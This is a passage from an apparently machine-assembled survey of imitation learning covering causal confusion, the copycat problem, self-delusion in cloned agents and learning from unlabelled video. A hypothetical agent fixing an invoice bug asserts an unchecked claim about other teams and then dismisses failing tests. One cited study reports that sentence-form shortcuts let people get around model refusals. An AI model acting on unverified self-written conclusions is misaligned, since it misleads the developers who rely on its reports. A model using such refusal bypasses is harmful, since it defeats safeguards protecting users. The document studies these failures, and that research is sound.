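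Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem. They expect it when an expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the learner can recover past actions from its input. Two consecutive camera frames are often enough to recover them. In their tests, a simulated walker fell because it failed to bend its extended right knee, and some simulated cheetahs never started to move.

Removing the history isn't a good solution, because the learner needs some of the information in it, such as the speed of the car in front. Wen and colleagues tested six simulated robots without velocity readings, and in five of the six, a learner that saw two frames did better than one that saw a single frame.

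They therefore remove only part of the information about the previous action. One network, the encoder, compresses the frames, and the policy acts on the compressed version. They train a second network, the adversary, to predict the previous action from that version, and train the encoder to make those predictions fail. This alone would remove too much, because the previous action and the correct next action have a lot in common. So they also give the adversary the correct next action. Removing what the two actions share then no longer makes the adversary's predictions worse, so the encoder learns to remove the other information it has kept about the previous action. They also penalize the encoder for passing on more information than the policy needs.

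The method raised average reward from 293 to 1,086 for Hopper (expert: 1,780) and from 592 to 1,296 for the walker (expert: 2,428). A humanoid robot remained far below its expert (671 against 4,963). In Hopper, a version without the further penalty was about ten times worse than plain behavior cloning at predicting the expert's held-out actions but earned more than twice the reward, so choosing between the two models by held-out error would have meant keeping the one that earned less.

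Wen and colleagues have not yet found a significant improvement when the input is images. Planners for self-driving cars also still have the problem. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes two other remedies. One penalizes leaked information about past actions, and the other, which is simpler, hides the car's past positions in half of the training examples. The simpler remedy may not carry over to other tasks, because hiding past frames at random did worse than plain cloning on five of Wen and colleagues' six robots.

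A language-model agent usually has its previous commands word for word in its input, so it wouldn't need to infer them. If programmers tend to open several files in a row before editing one, an agent imitating them could learn that the best predictor of opening a file is having just opened one. This example is hypothetical. Hidden context can also make an agent repeat itself.

### When nobody knows which input misleads

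*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) introduces OREO, a method for cases where designers can't identify in advance which part of the input will mislead the learner. In its opening example, a learner trained on Pong with the score visible played badly whether or not the score was covered during the test, while one trained with the score covered did well in both conditions.

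OREO first trains a network to label each image patch with one of 512 codes, so that similar-looking things, such as the paddles or the digits of the score, tend to get the same code. While the policy trains, OREO selects each code with a probability of one half and hides every patch that has it. A policy that relies on one object fails whenever that object is hidden, so the policy has to learn to use all of them.

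On 27 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen, OREO raised the average score from 73.2% to 105.6% of human level. The median rose only from 44.1% to 51.2%, so a few games account for much of the gain. In the driving simulator CARLA, the success rate rose from 43% to 70% on routes with one turn, and from 18% to 30% on routes with moving obstacles. The method works only on images. It doesn't identify which objects are causes, so it makes the policy depend less on the pedestrian as well as on the brake light. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) point out in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* that OREO weakens the learner's attention to the misleading object but doesn't eliminate it.

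Their own method removes the object completely, provided that someone can choose each demonstration's starting state. No action comes before that state, so if it is random, the usual link through past actions is missing. The algorithm keeps an input if at least one variable describing the starting state is statistically related both to that input and to one of the expert's next few actions. Otherwise, it hides the input.

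Pfrommer and colleagues tried this on a simulated cart that balances a pole, where a colored square in the image showed the previous push. The square had almost no relation to the random starting state, so the algorithm hid it, and the learner did nearly as well as one whose images had the square covered by hand. The algorithm worked less well on a two-jointed arm, probably because the image features weren't cleanly separated. They also proved that with unlimited demonstrations the algorithm almost surely won't hide a true cause. The proof assumes that the expert ignores irrelevant information and that her decision rule stays the same over time.

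A company can't restart last year's jobs from random positions, but if it commissions new ones, it could assign sender names to the bug reports at random. That would break the link between the billing team and the library fix before training begins.

*Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2021) looks for the causes in the recordings. It uses a criterion called Granger causality, which keeps a feature if its past values improve predictions of the car's speed. Only 2 of 128 features passed. The resulting model reduced the rate at which cars stopped and failed to start again by more than 75%, and collisions with other cars by more than 30%. But the criterion identifies true causes only if the data include everything that influences the speed. When some context is hidden, a feature that merely predicts well could pass.

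The most recent example is the simplest to fix. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) leave a large robot model unchanged and train a small module to correct it, using a human operator's takeovers as data. The module's target is the operator's action minus the large model's action. If the module receives the large model's action as an input, it can cancel that action and substitute its own guess at the operator's. Guo and colleagues proved that training the module is then equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch, and that more data doesn't remove the shortcut. A small module can't clone an operator well from a handful of takeovers. They solved this by withholding the large model's action from the module. With two hours of human data, the complete system raised a robot's success rate at inserting a plug into a socket from 10.0%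 to 53.3%.

Guo and colleagues call causal confusion "a standing hazard of imitation learning", because each case has needed its own fix and nobody has shown that these fixes transfer. They also mention researchers who deny that it is a separate problem and blame covariate shift. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) similarly recommends diagnosing failed imitation by checking data coverage, the length of the history and changes at deployment. The two views overlap, since De Haan and colleagues describe causal confusion as an effect of covariate shift, and enough DAgger queries can correct it. In practice, the disagreement is mostly about whether to remove an input or collect data from more situations.

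### Signs left in finished work

People assemble finished work after making the decision, so it contains many traces of the outcome. A merged patch often comes with tests that the programmer wrote once she knew the fix. If the training input includes those tests, the learner may be able to identify which function to edit from their names alone, but the tests for a new task won't exist yet.

*Sage-A1.5* (2026) describes how one team dealt with this when training an AI agent on software repairs and other tasks. The developers split the reference change into the fix and the tests, restricted the agent's access to both while it worked, and brought in the tests only for grading. They also blocked outside network access and checked the recorded attempts for signs that the solution had leaked. This is input masking by hand, and it works because the developers know which files can't exist at the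 start of a real job. However, it doesn't measure how much harm the leak would have done.

In legal judgments, a whole section can reflect the decision. *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) explains that a judge usually settles the facts of a case only when reaching the judgment. The statement of facts in a published judgment is therefore partly a product of the decision that appears to follow from it. Even so, *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) finds that many studies "predict" verdicts from judgment texts that already contain the verdict.

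*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal. Its classifiers predicted a win, a loss or another outcome from a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts. A language model had written the summaries from the judgments, using a prompt designed to leave out the outcome, but human reviewers still found language that revealed the outcome in about a quarter of the test claims.

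The researchers then had a language model flag suspicious phrases among the 5,000 three-word phrases that their best simple classifier used. It flagged 200, including "claimant failed to". The scores below are macro-F1, which averages performance over the three outcomes and has a maximum of 100:

| Classifier | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All phrases | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 flagged phrases | 56.07 |
| All phrases in training, flagged ones removed for the test | 60.85 |
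| Flagged phrases removed before training | 61.62 |

Law PhD students who saw the same summaries scored about 51, lower than the classifier scored with only the flagged 4% of phrases. But removing those phrases barely lowered the classifier's score, which suggests that the rest of the text held much the same information. How reassuring this is depends on how accurate the flags are. When a law professor checked a sample of 30 phrases, the language model's labels matched the professor's only 53% of the time. One flagged phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", seems to name a type of claim, which is known before the hearing. The unflagged text also comes from summaries of finished judgments, so it may still contain subtler traces of the outcome.

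Watson and colleagues cite earlier work on the European Court of Human Rights in which models performed worse when they had to use documents from before the judgment. Those documents may also have lacked relevant facts, so losing the shortcut may not explain the whole drop.

House style could mislead a learner in the same way. If one partner in a law firm handles all the risky cases and always opens with a numbered list of issues, a model trained on the firm's memos might learn to advise caution whenever it sees a numbered list. This too is only an illustration, but *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) offers related evidence. It reports that language models rely on links between a sentence's grammatical form and its subject area, and that people can exploit this to get around a model's refusals. The explanation is speculative for GPT-4o and Llama 4, because outsiders can't confirm their training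 data. The experiments also didn't include reasoning models.

### Shortcuts in fine-tuned models and agents

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of shortcuts on fine-tuning in controlled experiments, which planted misleading patterns in data for mathematics, instruction following and questions about documents. The experiments compared SFT with two methods that learn from judgments of which answers are better. Models often, but not always, did worse when the pattern held in 90% of the examples than when it held in 10%, and no training method was best throughout.

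*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) has a good design for detecting such a shortcut. Its training set has 4,038 restaurant reviews, selected so that every positive review mentions the ambiance and no negative one does. The model learns to predict a positive review when ambiance is mentioned. The 4,279 test cases are the reviews that break this pattern, such as complaints about the ambiance. An ordinary held-out sample of the selected reviews would not have revealed the shortcut. The equivalent for the developer's patches would be to test the learner on the few jobs where the sender and the list of callers imply different fixes.

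*Align While Search* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest result for agents. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on expert searches for objects in simulated households, then tested it in homes with similar layouts but different object locations. In 84.5% of its searches, the agent visited the rooms in an order it had seen in training. The experts presumably went where the objects were likely to be, but the agent seems to have learned to associate the route with the floor plan.

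Fine-tuning may not be the only cause, since the base model, GPT-4o-mini, already searched repetitively. The experts' order is also a sensible first guess when the agent knows nothing about the new home. The mistake is to keep following that order after the rooms already searched suggest that things are kept elsewhere.

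## When a model treats its own actions as evidence

A learner may also persist in a mistake because it misreads its own earlier actions. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan et al., 2022) describes a self-driving car that learns from drivers who have heard the weather forecast. The drivers slow down on icy days even where the ice isn't visible, so in the recordings a fast car is good evidence that there is no ice. The self-driving car doesn't get the forecast. If it happens to go fast and treats its own speed as the same kind of evidence, it will infer that there is no ice and keep going fast.

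This is self-delusion, which appeared in the invoice example when a model began by editing a library and then wrote that no other team would mind. It differs from the brake light mistake because a driver's speed does depend on what she knows about the ice. Inferring what she knows from her speed is therefore correct for every recording, and becomes wrong only when the learner takes over the driving.

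### Observing an action and choosing one

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem to two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of her choices, which don't show what she knew. It gives each box a probability of 1/2 of holding the prize until it sees her choose, and then correctly predicts a prize with certainty. When the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random. Its input then looks exactly like a record of the expert picking that box, so it again predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is 1/2.

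A person who sees a neighbor leave with an umbrella has reason to expect rain, because the neighbor may have checked the forecast. The same person learns nothing about the weather from grabbing an umbrella without checking. Researchers call the first kind of update conditioning on an action. An action set without regard to its usual causes, such as switching on the brake light by hand, is called an intervention and written do(*a*). An intervention provides no evidence about the action's usual causes, but its effects are still informative. For example, if one of two boxes holds a prize and a model opens one and finds a frog, it should conclude that the prize is in the other.

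Let *c* be the hidden context, *s*ᵢ what the learner sees at step *i*, *a*ᵢ the action taken there, and *h*ₜ the history up to the decision at step *t*. If the expert took all the actions in the history, the probability of each context is

$$p_{\text{clone}}(c \mid h_t) \;\propto\; p(c) \prod_{i<t} \pi_E(a_i \mid s_i, c)\; p(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, c)$$

If the learner took them without knowing *c*, it is

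$$p_{\text{correct}}(c \mid h_t) \;\propto\; p(c) \prod_{i<t} p(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, c)$$

The second formula lacks the factor π_E, the probability that the expert would have taken that action in that context. Either estimate gives a policy, which averages the expert's policy over the possible contexts:

$$\pi(a_t \mid h_t) = \sum_c p(c \mid h_t)\, \pi_E(a_t \mid s_t, c)$$

Behavior cloning converges to the policy that uses the first estimate, because that policy best predicts the expert's next action in her own records. More data and a larger model only bring the learner closer to that policy.

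### Five arms and unreliable feedback

A bandit is a standard exercise, named after slot machines, in which a player repeatedly chooses among several arms. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) adapts one from Ortega and colleagues. One arm is correct for the whole attempt, and only the expert knows which. After each pull, the player sees positive or negative feedback, which is sometimes wrong.

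Suppose there are five arms, the expert pulls a wrong one 10% of the time, and the feedback is wrong 30% of the time. The learner pulls an arm at random and gets negative feedback. The cloned model gives the hypothesis that this arm is correct a weight of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, since the expert would probably have pulled it and the feedback would have to be wrong. It gives each of the other four arms a weight of 0.025 × 0.7 = 0.0175. The cloned model therefore gives the pulled arm a probability of 0.27 / (0.27 + 4 × 0.0175), or about 79%. The correct calculation leaves out the expert's probabilities and gives 0.3 / (0.3 + 4 × 0.7), or about 10%.

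| Probability that the pulled arm is correct | Cloned model | Correct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Before any pull | 20% | 20% |
| After one pull with negative feedback | 79% | 10% |
| After a second such pull of the same arm | 98% | 4% |

After one bad result, the cloned model has a 72% chance of pulling the same arm again, compared with 11% under the correct calculation. After two, it assigns a probability close to 1 to its random choice having been right.

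Each pull multiplies the odds in favor of the pulled arm over any one of the others by 0.9/0.025 = 36, while negative feedback divides them by only 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. The feedback could outweigh the pull only if it were wrong less than about once in 37 times. An expert who errs half the time is safer to clone because her choice of an arm multiplies the odds by only 4, which feedback can outweigh if it is wrong less than one time in five.

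Since these factors multiply at every step, a small difference in reliability can determine whether the cloned model recovers or gets stuck. Swamy and colleagues ran both calculations for 2,000 pulls across many combinations of expert error and feedback noise. The correct calculation matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. Cloning had a sharp boundary between success and failure, and it succeeded over a wider range of feedback noise when the expert made more mistakes. Where it failed, the model kept pulling the first arm it had chosen, so it was right in one attempt out of five. Swamy and colleagues call this latching. This behavior looks like the copycat problem, but here the repeated action stands in for a fact the learner can't see.

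### What trained networks do

The bandit learners in that experiment computed their estimates from the formulas, so the experiment didn't show whether a network trained only to predict actions would behave the same way. Vuorio and colleagues tested this with a recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier steps, on a version where the expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time. They generated new demonstrations for every training update so the network couldn't overfit to a small dataset. The network's choices closely followed the cloned formula, both on the expert's recordings and when it acted on its own.

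Vuorio and colleagues found similar failures in three simulated control tasks. In one, a lunar lander's left and right engine controls were sometimes swapped, and only the expert knew when. In the others, a running robot had to reach a target speed and a four-legged robot had to reach a goal, with only noisy hints about the speed or goal. A cloned network with memory did much worse than an otherwise identical learner that was told the hidden context. However, they had deliberately made the environments noisy, which favors self-delusion. They expect it to be strongest when the expert acts predictably in an unpredictable environment. When the environment's responses quickly reveal the context, the two formulas give nearly the same answer.

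Swamy and colleagues tested whether a longer history helps a learner imitate an expert who has information the learner lacks. In one task, the expert saw a target speed, while the learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. In a second task, the learner had no information about the target for the first 200 steps and was then shown it. The last few steps of history should have helped the learner work out the target, but in both tasks, networks trained by behavioral cloning earned lower average reward when given that history. Learners trained on-policy with DAgger, where the expert labels situations that the learner reaches, showed no such sharp decline, and they eventually predicted the expert's actions better with history than without it.

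### Why on-policy training catches up

Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching to make a network use the correct formula. The learner predicts the expert's action, then samples an action of its own and carries it out. The expert, who knows the hidden context, says which action she would have taken, and the learner is trained to predict that answer. The learner's own past actions are now unrelated to the context, so treating them as evidence makes its predictions worse.

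The procedure resembles DAgger, a method designed to deal with covariate shift. But covariate shift does no harm if the learner can predict the expert's action exactly, whereas a cloned model would still wrongly treat its own actions as evidence even with unlimited data and capacity.

Recorded demonstrations can't simply replace the expert here. If the learner picks a different action from the one in the recording, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. Switching to a recording that begins with the learner's action doesn't help, because the expert in that recording may have chosen the action in a different context.

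Swamy and colleagues proved how much difference on-policy training makes over a long attempt. Their measure is the average imitation gap, the expert's reward per step minus the learner's. As the attempt gets longer, the gap obeys

$$\text{on-policy: gap} \le H\,\epsilon_{\text{on}}(\infty) \qquad\qquad \text{off-policy: gap} \le \sum_{t} \epsilon_{\text{off}}(t)$$

Here ε_on(∞) is the error that eventually remains when the learner imitates the expert in situations it reached itself, and *H* limits the loss from one mistake if the expert takes over afterwards. The off-policy bound adds up the errors ε_off(*t*) from every step, including the early ones, when the learner can't yet infer the context. An on-policy learner can therefore perform badly at first and still match the expert's average, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for a cloned learner.

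The result depends on two conditions. First, the learner must eventually be able to infer enough about the context from the history to act as the expert would. The bandit violates this condition if the feedback is wrong exactly half the time, because the learner then cannot identify the correct arm, however many times it pulls.

Second, the learner must be able to repair early mistakes. The Cliff problem, which Swamy and colleagues use in a related proof, violates this condition because a learner that steps off the cliff gets no further reward. If the learner steps off with probability 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*, its error rate falls to 1% by step 99, but by then there is a 99% chance that it has already fallen. *H* grows with the length of the task here, so the on-policy bound gives only a weak guarantee.

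Both conditions could fail for the invoice bug. If no test covers the payments team's code, the agent may get no sign that it chose the wrong fix, and by the time the accounts are wrong, the damage may be hard to undo. The theorem also concerns long-run averages, so it guarantees little when an agent submits one patch and moves on.

Even with the correct formula, a learner won't gather information that the expert never gathered. In the tiger puzzle, it would avoid self-delusion but still wouldn't listen at the doors.

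Vuorio and colleagues found a way to train the learner without asking the expert further questions, as long as the learner can practice in the environment. While the learner explores, a second network learns to infer the context from how the environment responds. The learner's actions there don't depend on the true context, so the network doesn't learn to treat them as evidence about it. The network then estimates the context behind each of the expert's recordings, and the learner clones her actions with that estimate as an input. This method matched DAgger in two of the three control tasks and came close in the third. Vuorio and colleagues also proved that recordings alone can be enough, but only with infinitely many of them, each infinitely long and repeatedly covering every combination of situation and action.

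### A diagnosis that nobody checked

In text, a model's actions are the words it writes. Suppose an agent working on the invoice bug writes, "No other team relies on the old rounding, so the library is safe to change." The developer would write this only when she knew it was true. The agent hasn't asked anyone, and the probability is still 70%, but the sentence is now part of its input. In the developer's records, such a sentence comes before a library fix and a closed ticket. If a test in the payments code then fails, the agent may dismiss the failure, because failures that occurred after she had checked were usually unrelated.

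Ortega and colleagues consider a hypothetical text in which a person writes the first and third words and a model writes the second. The model should infer what the person knows only from the person's own words, but ordinary next-token prediction also uses the model's word. The error is small if the rest of the text makes the facts clear.

An agent can't ignore what it has written, because it needs to reuse things like a sum it has worked out or a file name it has noted. But it should trust a written conclusion only as much as the observations behind it, however confidently it worded the conclusion.

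Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured a related effect in language models. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to words, and at every turn it had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with answers that had a chosen error rate, then checked whether it updated the total correctly at turn 100, even if the previous total was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect after an error-free history, got worse when the history contained mistakes.

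This differs from inventing a diagnosis because no fact about the task was hidden here. A possible explanation is that a history full of errors is evidence of an error-prone author, and a model that predicts the most likely continuation writes as that author would. Models that take a wrong turn in ordinary conversation don't recover, according to earlier work cited in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026).

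### Planning for a less capable successor

A model can also be wrong about who will take its future actions. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) calls this predictor-policy incoherence. It arises when someone trains a model on many people's good and bad attempts, then asks it what a successful person would do next.

In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. If the first card is a heart, the player wins half the time whatever comes next, and every other sequence loses. Suppose the model learns from players who choose at random. Those who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because they usually choose a heart later. Two thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart, and a model that imitates winners starts with a heart two thirds of the time. After a first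 diamond, the model would always choose two more, because every winner who started that way did. But it usually avoids this opening, even though it's the best one, because the random players rarely followed it with two more diamonds.

Retraining the model on its own winning games corrects this. Its chance of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5, with the odds doubling each time. Douglas and colleagues proved that this retraining converges to an optimal policy if the first policy gives every action some chance. Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, later refined the definition, because a policy can correctly anticipate its own future actions without being optimal. They proved that retraining a model on its own actions reduces incoherence and raises its reward.

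In a tic-tac-toe experiment, two rounds of retraining raised a small model's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first against a random opponent, with a win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5. The measured incoherence didn't fall steadily, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns only the limit.

A company archive could produce the same problem. If most developers who start rewriting a module give up halfway, a model imitating successful jobs may make small patches even when it could finish the rewrite.

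### How far reinforcement learning corrects the error

Retraining on a model's own actions helps with both problems, and one objection to this argument is that AI companies already do it. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with a score, uses the model's own attempts. An agent that invents a diagnosis and builds on it will tend to score badly if the score depends on whether the diagnosis was right. But a grader who judges a legal memo by how sure it sounds would reward the delusion.

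Douglas and colleagues tested the reply with a simulated padlock that has 15 switches. Ten positions in the code were always the same and the other five varied, but the experts in the training data knew all 15. The cloned model learned the fixed positions, but it also came to expect the lock to open once it had set the last switches, as it always had for the experts. An equally long period of training on the model's own attempts, with the failures labeled as failures, reduced a measure of this false expectation from 1.39 to 0.18. The success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because imitation had already taught the model most of what it could know about the code. A model trained only on random attempts succeeded 0.05% of the time.

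The evidence from language models is more mixed. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* that a small model, Gemma 2 2B, tended to repeat whichever bandit arm appeared most often in its history, even if that arm's rewards were low. They suspect that supervised pretraining causes this. Reinforcement learning cut the share of such choices from 70% to 35% when the history contained up to ten repetitions, but the share stayed high when it contained many more. The larger Gemma 2 27B mostly avoided the habit without this training.

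The same researchers also fine-tuned the small model on the choices of a standard bandit algorithm called UCB, and the model performed about as well as UCB. Cloning works here because UCB chooses each arm using only the past pulls and rewards, which the learner can also see, so there is no hidden context for the learner to be wrong about.

Sinha and colleagues found that versions of Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering were unaffected by earlier errors, even when every previous answer was wrong. The training may have shifted these models away from continuing the text and toward getting the answer right. But the setup also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, and this may have helped them treat each turn independently. Deleting the history was enough to help models that didn't reason first.

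Reinforcement learning can also, for a different reason, teach an agent to settle too early. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 models on bandits, some to imitate UCB and others with reinforcement learning. Both methods brought average results close to UCB's, and reinforcement learning transferred better to new kinds of bandits. But both also made the models more likely than before training to permanently abandon the best arm after a few unlucky pulls.

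## Learning from observation without recorded actions

Behavior cloning needs a record of the expert's actions, and a screen recording or tutorial video doesn't contain one. It shows a menu opening or a number changing, but not the click or keystroke that caused it. Researchers call learning from such material "imitation from observation."

The missing actions are often easy to guess. If the letter K appears in a document, somebody almost certainly pressed the K key. An inverse dynamics model makes these guesses by inferring which action turned one observed state into the next, while a forward dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and an action.

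### Behavioral Cloning from Observation

Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, set out a simple procedure. Before it sees any demonstration, the learner acts at random in its own environment and records each state *s*ᵢ, its action *a*ᵢ and the state that followed. It then fits an inverse dynamics model with parameters θ by maximizing

$$\sum_i \log p_\theta(a_i \mid s_i, s_{i+1})$$

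This resembles the behavior cloning objective, except that the model also takes the resulting state as an input. The learner then uses the model to pick the most probable action for each pair of consecutive states in the expert's demonstrations, which contain only states. It trains a policy on these guesses as if they were recorded actions. The policy can't take the next state as an input because that state won't exist yet when the learner has to act.

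The inverse dynamics model takes as input only the part of the state that describes the learner's own body, such as its joint angles. A robot can therefore fit the model once and reuse it for many tasks, without further practice for each new demonstration. However, random behavior seldom reaches the states an expert visits. An agent that presses random keys will learn what the letter keys do, but it is unlikely to build a chart in a spreadsheet. Torabi and colleagues therefore add an optional loop in which the learner runs its cloned policy, adds the results to the inverse dynamics model's training data, relabels the demonstrations and clones them again.

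### Video PreTraining in Minecraft

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI avoided random exploration by paying contractors to play Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building things. They recorded the contractors' keypresses and mouse movements and trained an inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of these recordings. They then found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft videos online and filtered them down to about 70,000 usable hours. The inverse dynamics model labeled this footage with actions, and a model with half a billion parameters learned to imitate them.

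On held-out contractor recordings, the inverse dynamics model predicted 90.6% of keypresses correctly and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movements. Its input included later frames as well as earlier ones, which makes the task much easier than choosing an action. If the inventory opens in the next frame, the model can identify the key the player pressed without representing why the player wanted the inventory. Baker and colleagues found the model about a hundred times more data-efficient than behavior cloning. In a smaller experiment, training it on more than about 100 hours of labeled data hardly improved the policies trained on its labels. Baker and colleagues estimated that the contractor data the method actually needs would cost about $2,000.

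The cloned model could chop down trees, turn the logs into planks and sometimes make a crafting table. It made 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, while the contractors made 5.44. Policy averaging probably explains part of the difference. The players in the videos had different plans, which the frames rarely show, so the model imitates a mixture of people who want a crafting table and people who are looking for a village. Baker and colleagues also couldn't direct the model to a particular task, although early experiments with captions made it weakly steerable.

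Further cloning on recordings of contractors building houses taught the model to make wooden and stone tools. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to a version fine-tuned on videos of the early game. The resulting model made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute attempts, compared with 12% for human players given the same goal. Reinforcement learning from scratch earned almost no reward. Imitation helped here because the videos showed most of the steps that trial and error had to combine. In the four-door example, the expert already knew which door to open, so the demonstrations never included using the keypad. The researchers also had to penalize the model for drifting from its cloned policy. Without the penalty, it progressed no further than crafting tables, probably because it forgot later skills before it could use them.

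### Latent actions

*Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* (Edwards, Sahni and colleagues, 2019) takes another approach. The learner first invents its own labels, called latent actions, and then works out which real actions they correspond to. The researchers compare this to watching a friend play a video game before picking up the joystick.

Suppose the learner assumes that there are four kinds of action. A network *G* then makes four predictions of how the state will change, one for each latent action *z*, and training corrects only the prediction that came closest:

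$$\min_z \big\| (s_{t+1} - s_t) - G(s_t, z) \big\|^2$$

Training corrects only the closest of the four predictions, so one latent action can come to represent moving left and another jumping. If it corrected all four, each would converge to the average change. The learner also estimates how likely the expert is to take each latent action in each state, which gives it a policy. It then tries real actions, finds the latent action that best explains each result, and learns to translate latent actions into real ones.

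On simple control tasks, the method matched the expert after a few steps of practice and did better than Behavioral Cloning from Observation. But it assumes a fixed set of actions with predictable effects, and it can't discover an action the expert never took.

Later methods such as LAPO represent the latent action as a list of numbers with no preset meaning. *Segment to Focus* (2026) describes the usual three stages. First, an inverse dynamics model compresses the difference between two frames into a latent action *z*, and a forward model learns to reproduce the second frame from the first frame and *z*. Then a policy learns to predict *z* for all the videos. Finally, a decoder learns to turn *z* into real actions from a small labeled dataset.

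Learning latent actions from video works when the expert's actions cause nearly everything that changes on screen. In ordinary video, the camera shakes and people walk past in the background. The latent action has to encode those changes too, because encoding them helps to reproduce the next frame.

In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) measured how much background videos, camera shake and color changes harm LAPO on four simulated bodies. With these distractions, LAPO did worse than cloning the few trajectories that had action labels. The researchers then improved the design, partly by predicting compressed features instead of pixels and by widening the latent action from 128 to 8,192 numbers. A narrow latent action is meant to encode only the expert's action, but it may encode the background instead if the background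 explains more of the change between frames.

Together, these changes made the latent actions eight times better, measured by how accurately a linear model could predict the real actions from them. But the agent's performance only doubled, and barely exceeded plain cloning. Using the available labels while learning the latent actions, instead of saving them for the decoder, helped more. With labels for 2.5% of the data, this raised performance by a factor of 4.2, to almost half that of an agent cloned from fully labeled data.

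Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, explain the failure mathematically. They write the next observation as

$$o' = o + q(a) + \varepsilon$$

where *o* is the current observation, *q*(*a*) the change caused by the action and ε the change caused by everything else. The forward model sees *o* but not ε, so any information about ε has to reach it through the latent action. For linear models, they proved that if the outside changes vary enough, every solution that minimizes the reconstruction error has a latent action that depends on them.

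They demonstrated the leak with pairs of videos in which different robots perform the same movement. The model inferred a latent action from a current frame showing the first robot and a next frame showing the second, then had to predict the next frame for the first robot. The prediction looked like the second robot, so the latent action contained more than the movement. The remedies they analyze include action labels and image features that respond less to the background. *Segment to Focus* tries to remedy the leak without action labels, using image segmentation to guide the model.

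Reconstruction error is therefore a poor guide for choosing between such models, just as held-out prediction error was for driving models that took their own history as input. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) recommends checking whether a latent action predicts effects the agent can control and stays the same when the camera or background changes.

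### Matching the expert's states

A learner can also skip labeling and practice until its behavior looks like the expert's. In the usual version, a network learns to distinguish the states the learner reaches from those in the demonstrations, and reinforcement learning rewards the learner for reaching states that the network classifies as the expert's.

An imitator can match the expert's distribution of individual states and still behave differently. *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2019) gives the example of two agents that go around a ring at the same speed in opposite directions. Their state distributions are identical because both spend equal time at every point. Comparing pairs of consecutive states distinguishes the two agents, because the pairs show the direction of movement.

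Matching pairs can still fall short of matching actions. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, worked out the difference exactly. Let ρ_π and ρ_E be the distributions of states and actions that the learner and the expert produce. If both act in an environment with the same dynamics, then

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_\pi(s,a)\,\|\,\rho_E(s,a)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_\pi(s,s')\,\|\,\rho_E(s,s')\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_\pi(a \mid s,s')\,\|\,\rho_E(a \mid s,s')\big)$$

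The right-hand side measures how much the learner and the expert disagree about which action produces a given change. If only one action can produce each change, the disagreement is zero and the learner loses nothing by not having the action labels. When a robot hand has more joints than it needs, many combinations of forces produce the same movement, so the learner can match every state and still apply the wrong forces. Yang and colleagues reduce an upper bound on the disagreement by encouraging the learner to vary its states and actions, which again requires practice in the environment.

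The methods differ considerably in what they require besides the demonstrations:

| Method | Real action labels | Practice in the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral Cloning from Observation | Only from the learner's own exploration | Before the demonstrations, optional afterwards |
| Video PreTraining | Some recordings of people acting | None for the cloning stage |
| Edwards and colleagues' latent actions | Only from the learner's own trials | A few steps after learning from the demonstrations |
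| LAPO and its successors | A small labeled set | None |
| Matching pairs of states | None from the expert | Throughout training |

A company that wants to train an agent from recordings of office work will usually prefer a method from the second or fourth row, because letting an untrained agent practice on live accounts would be reckless.

### Human hands and tutorial videos

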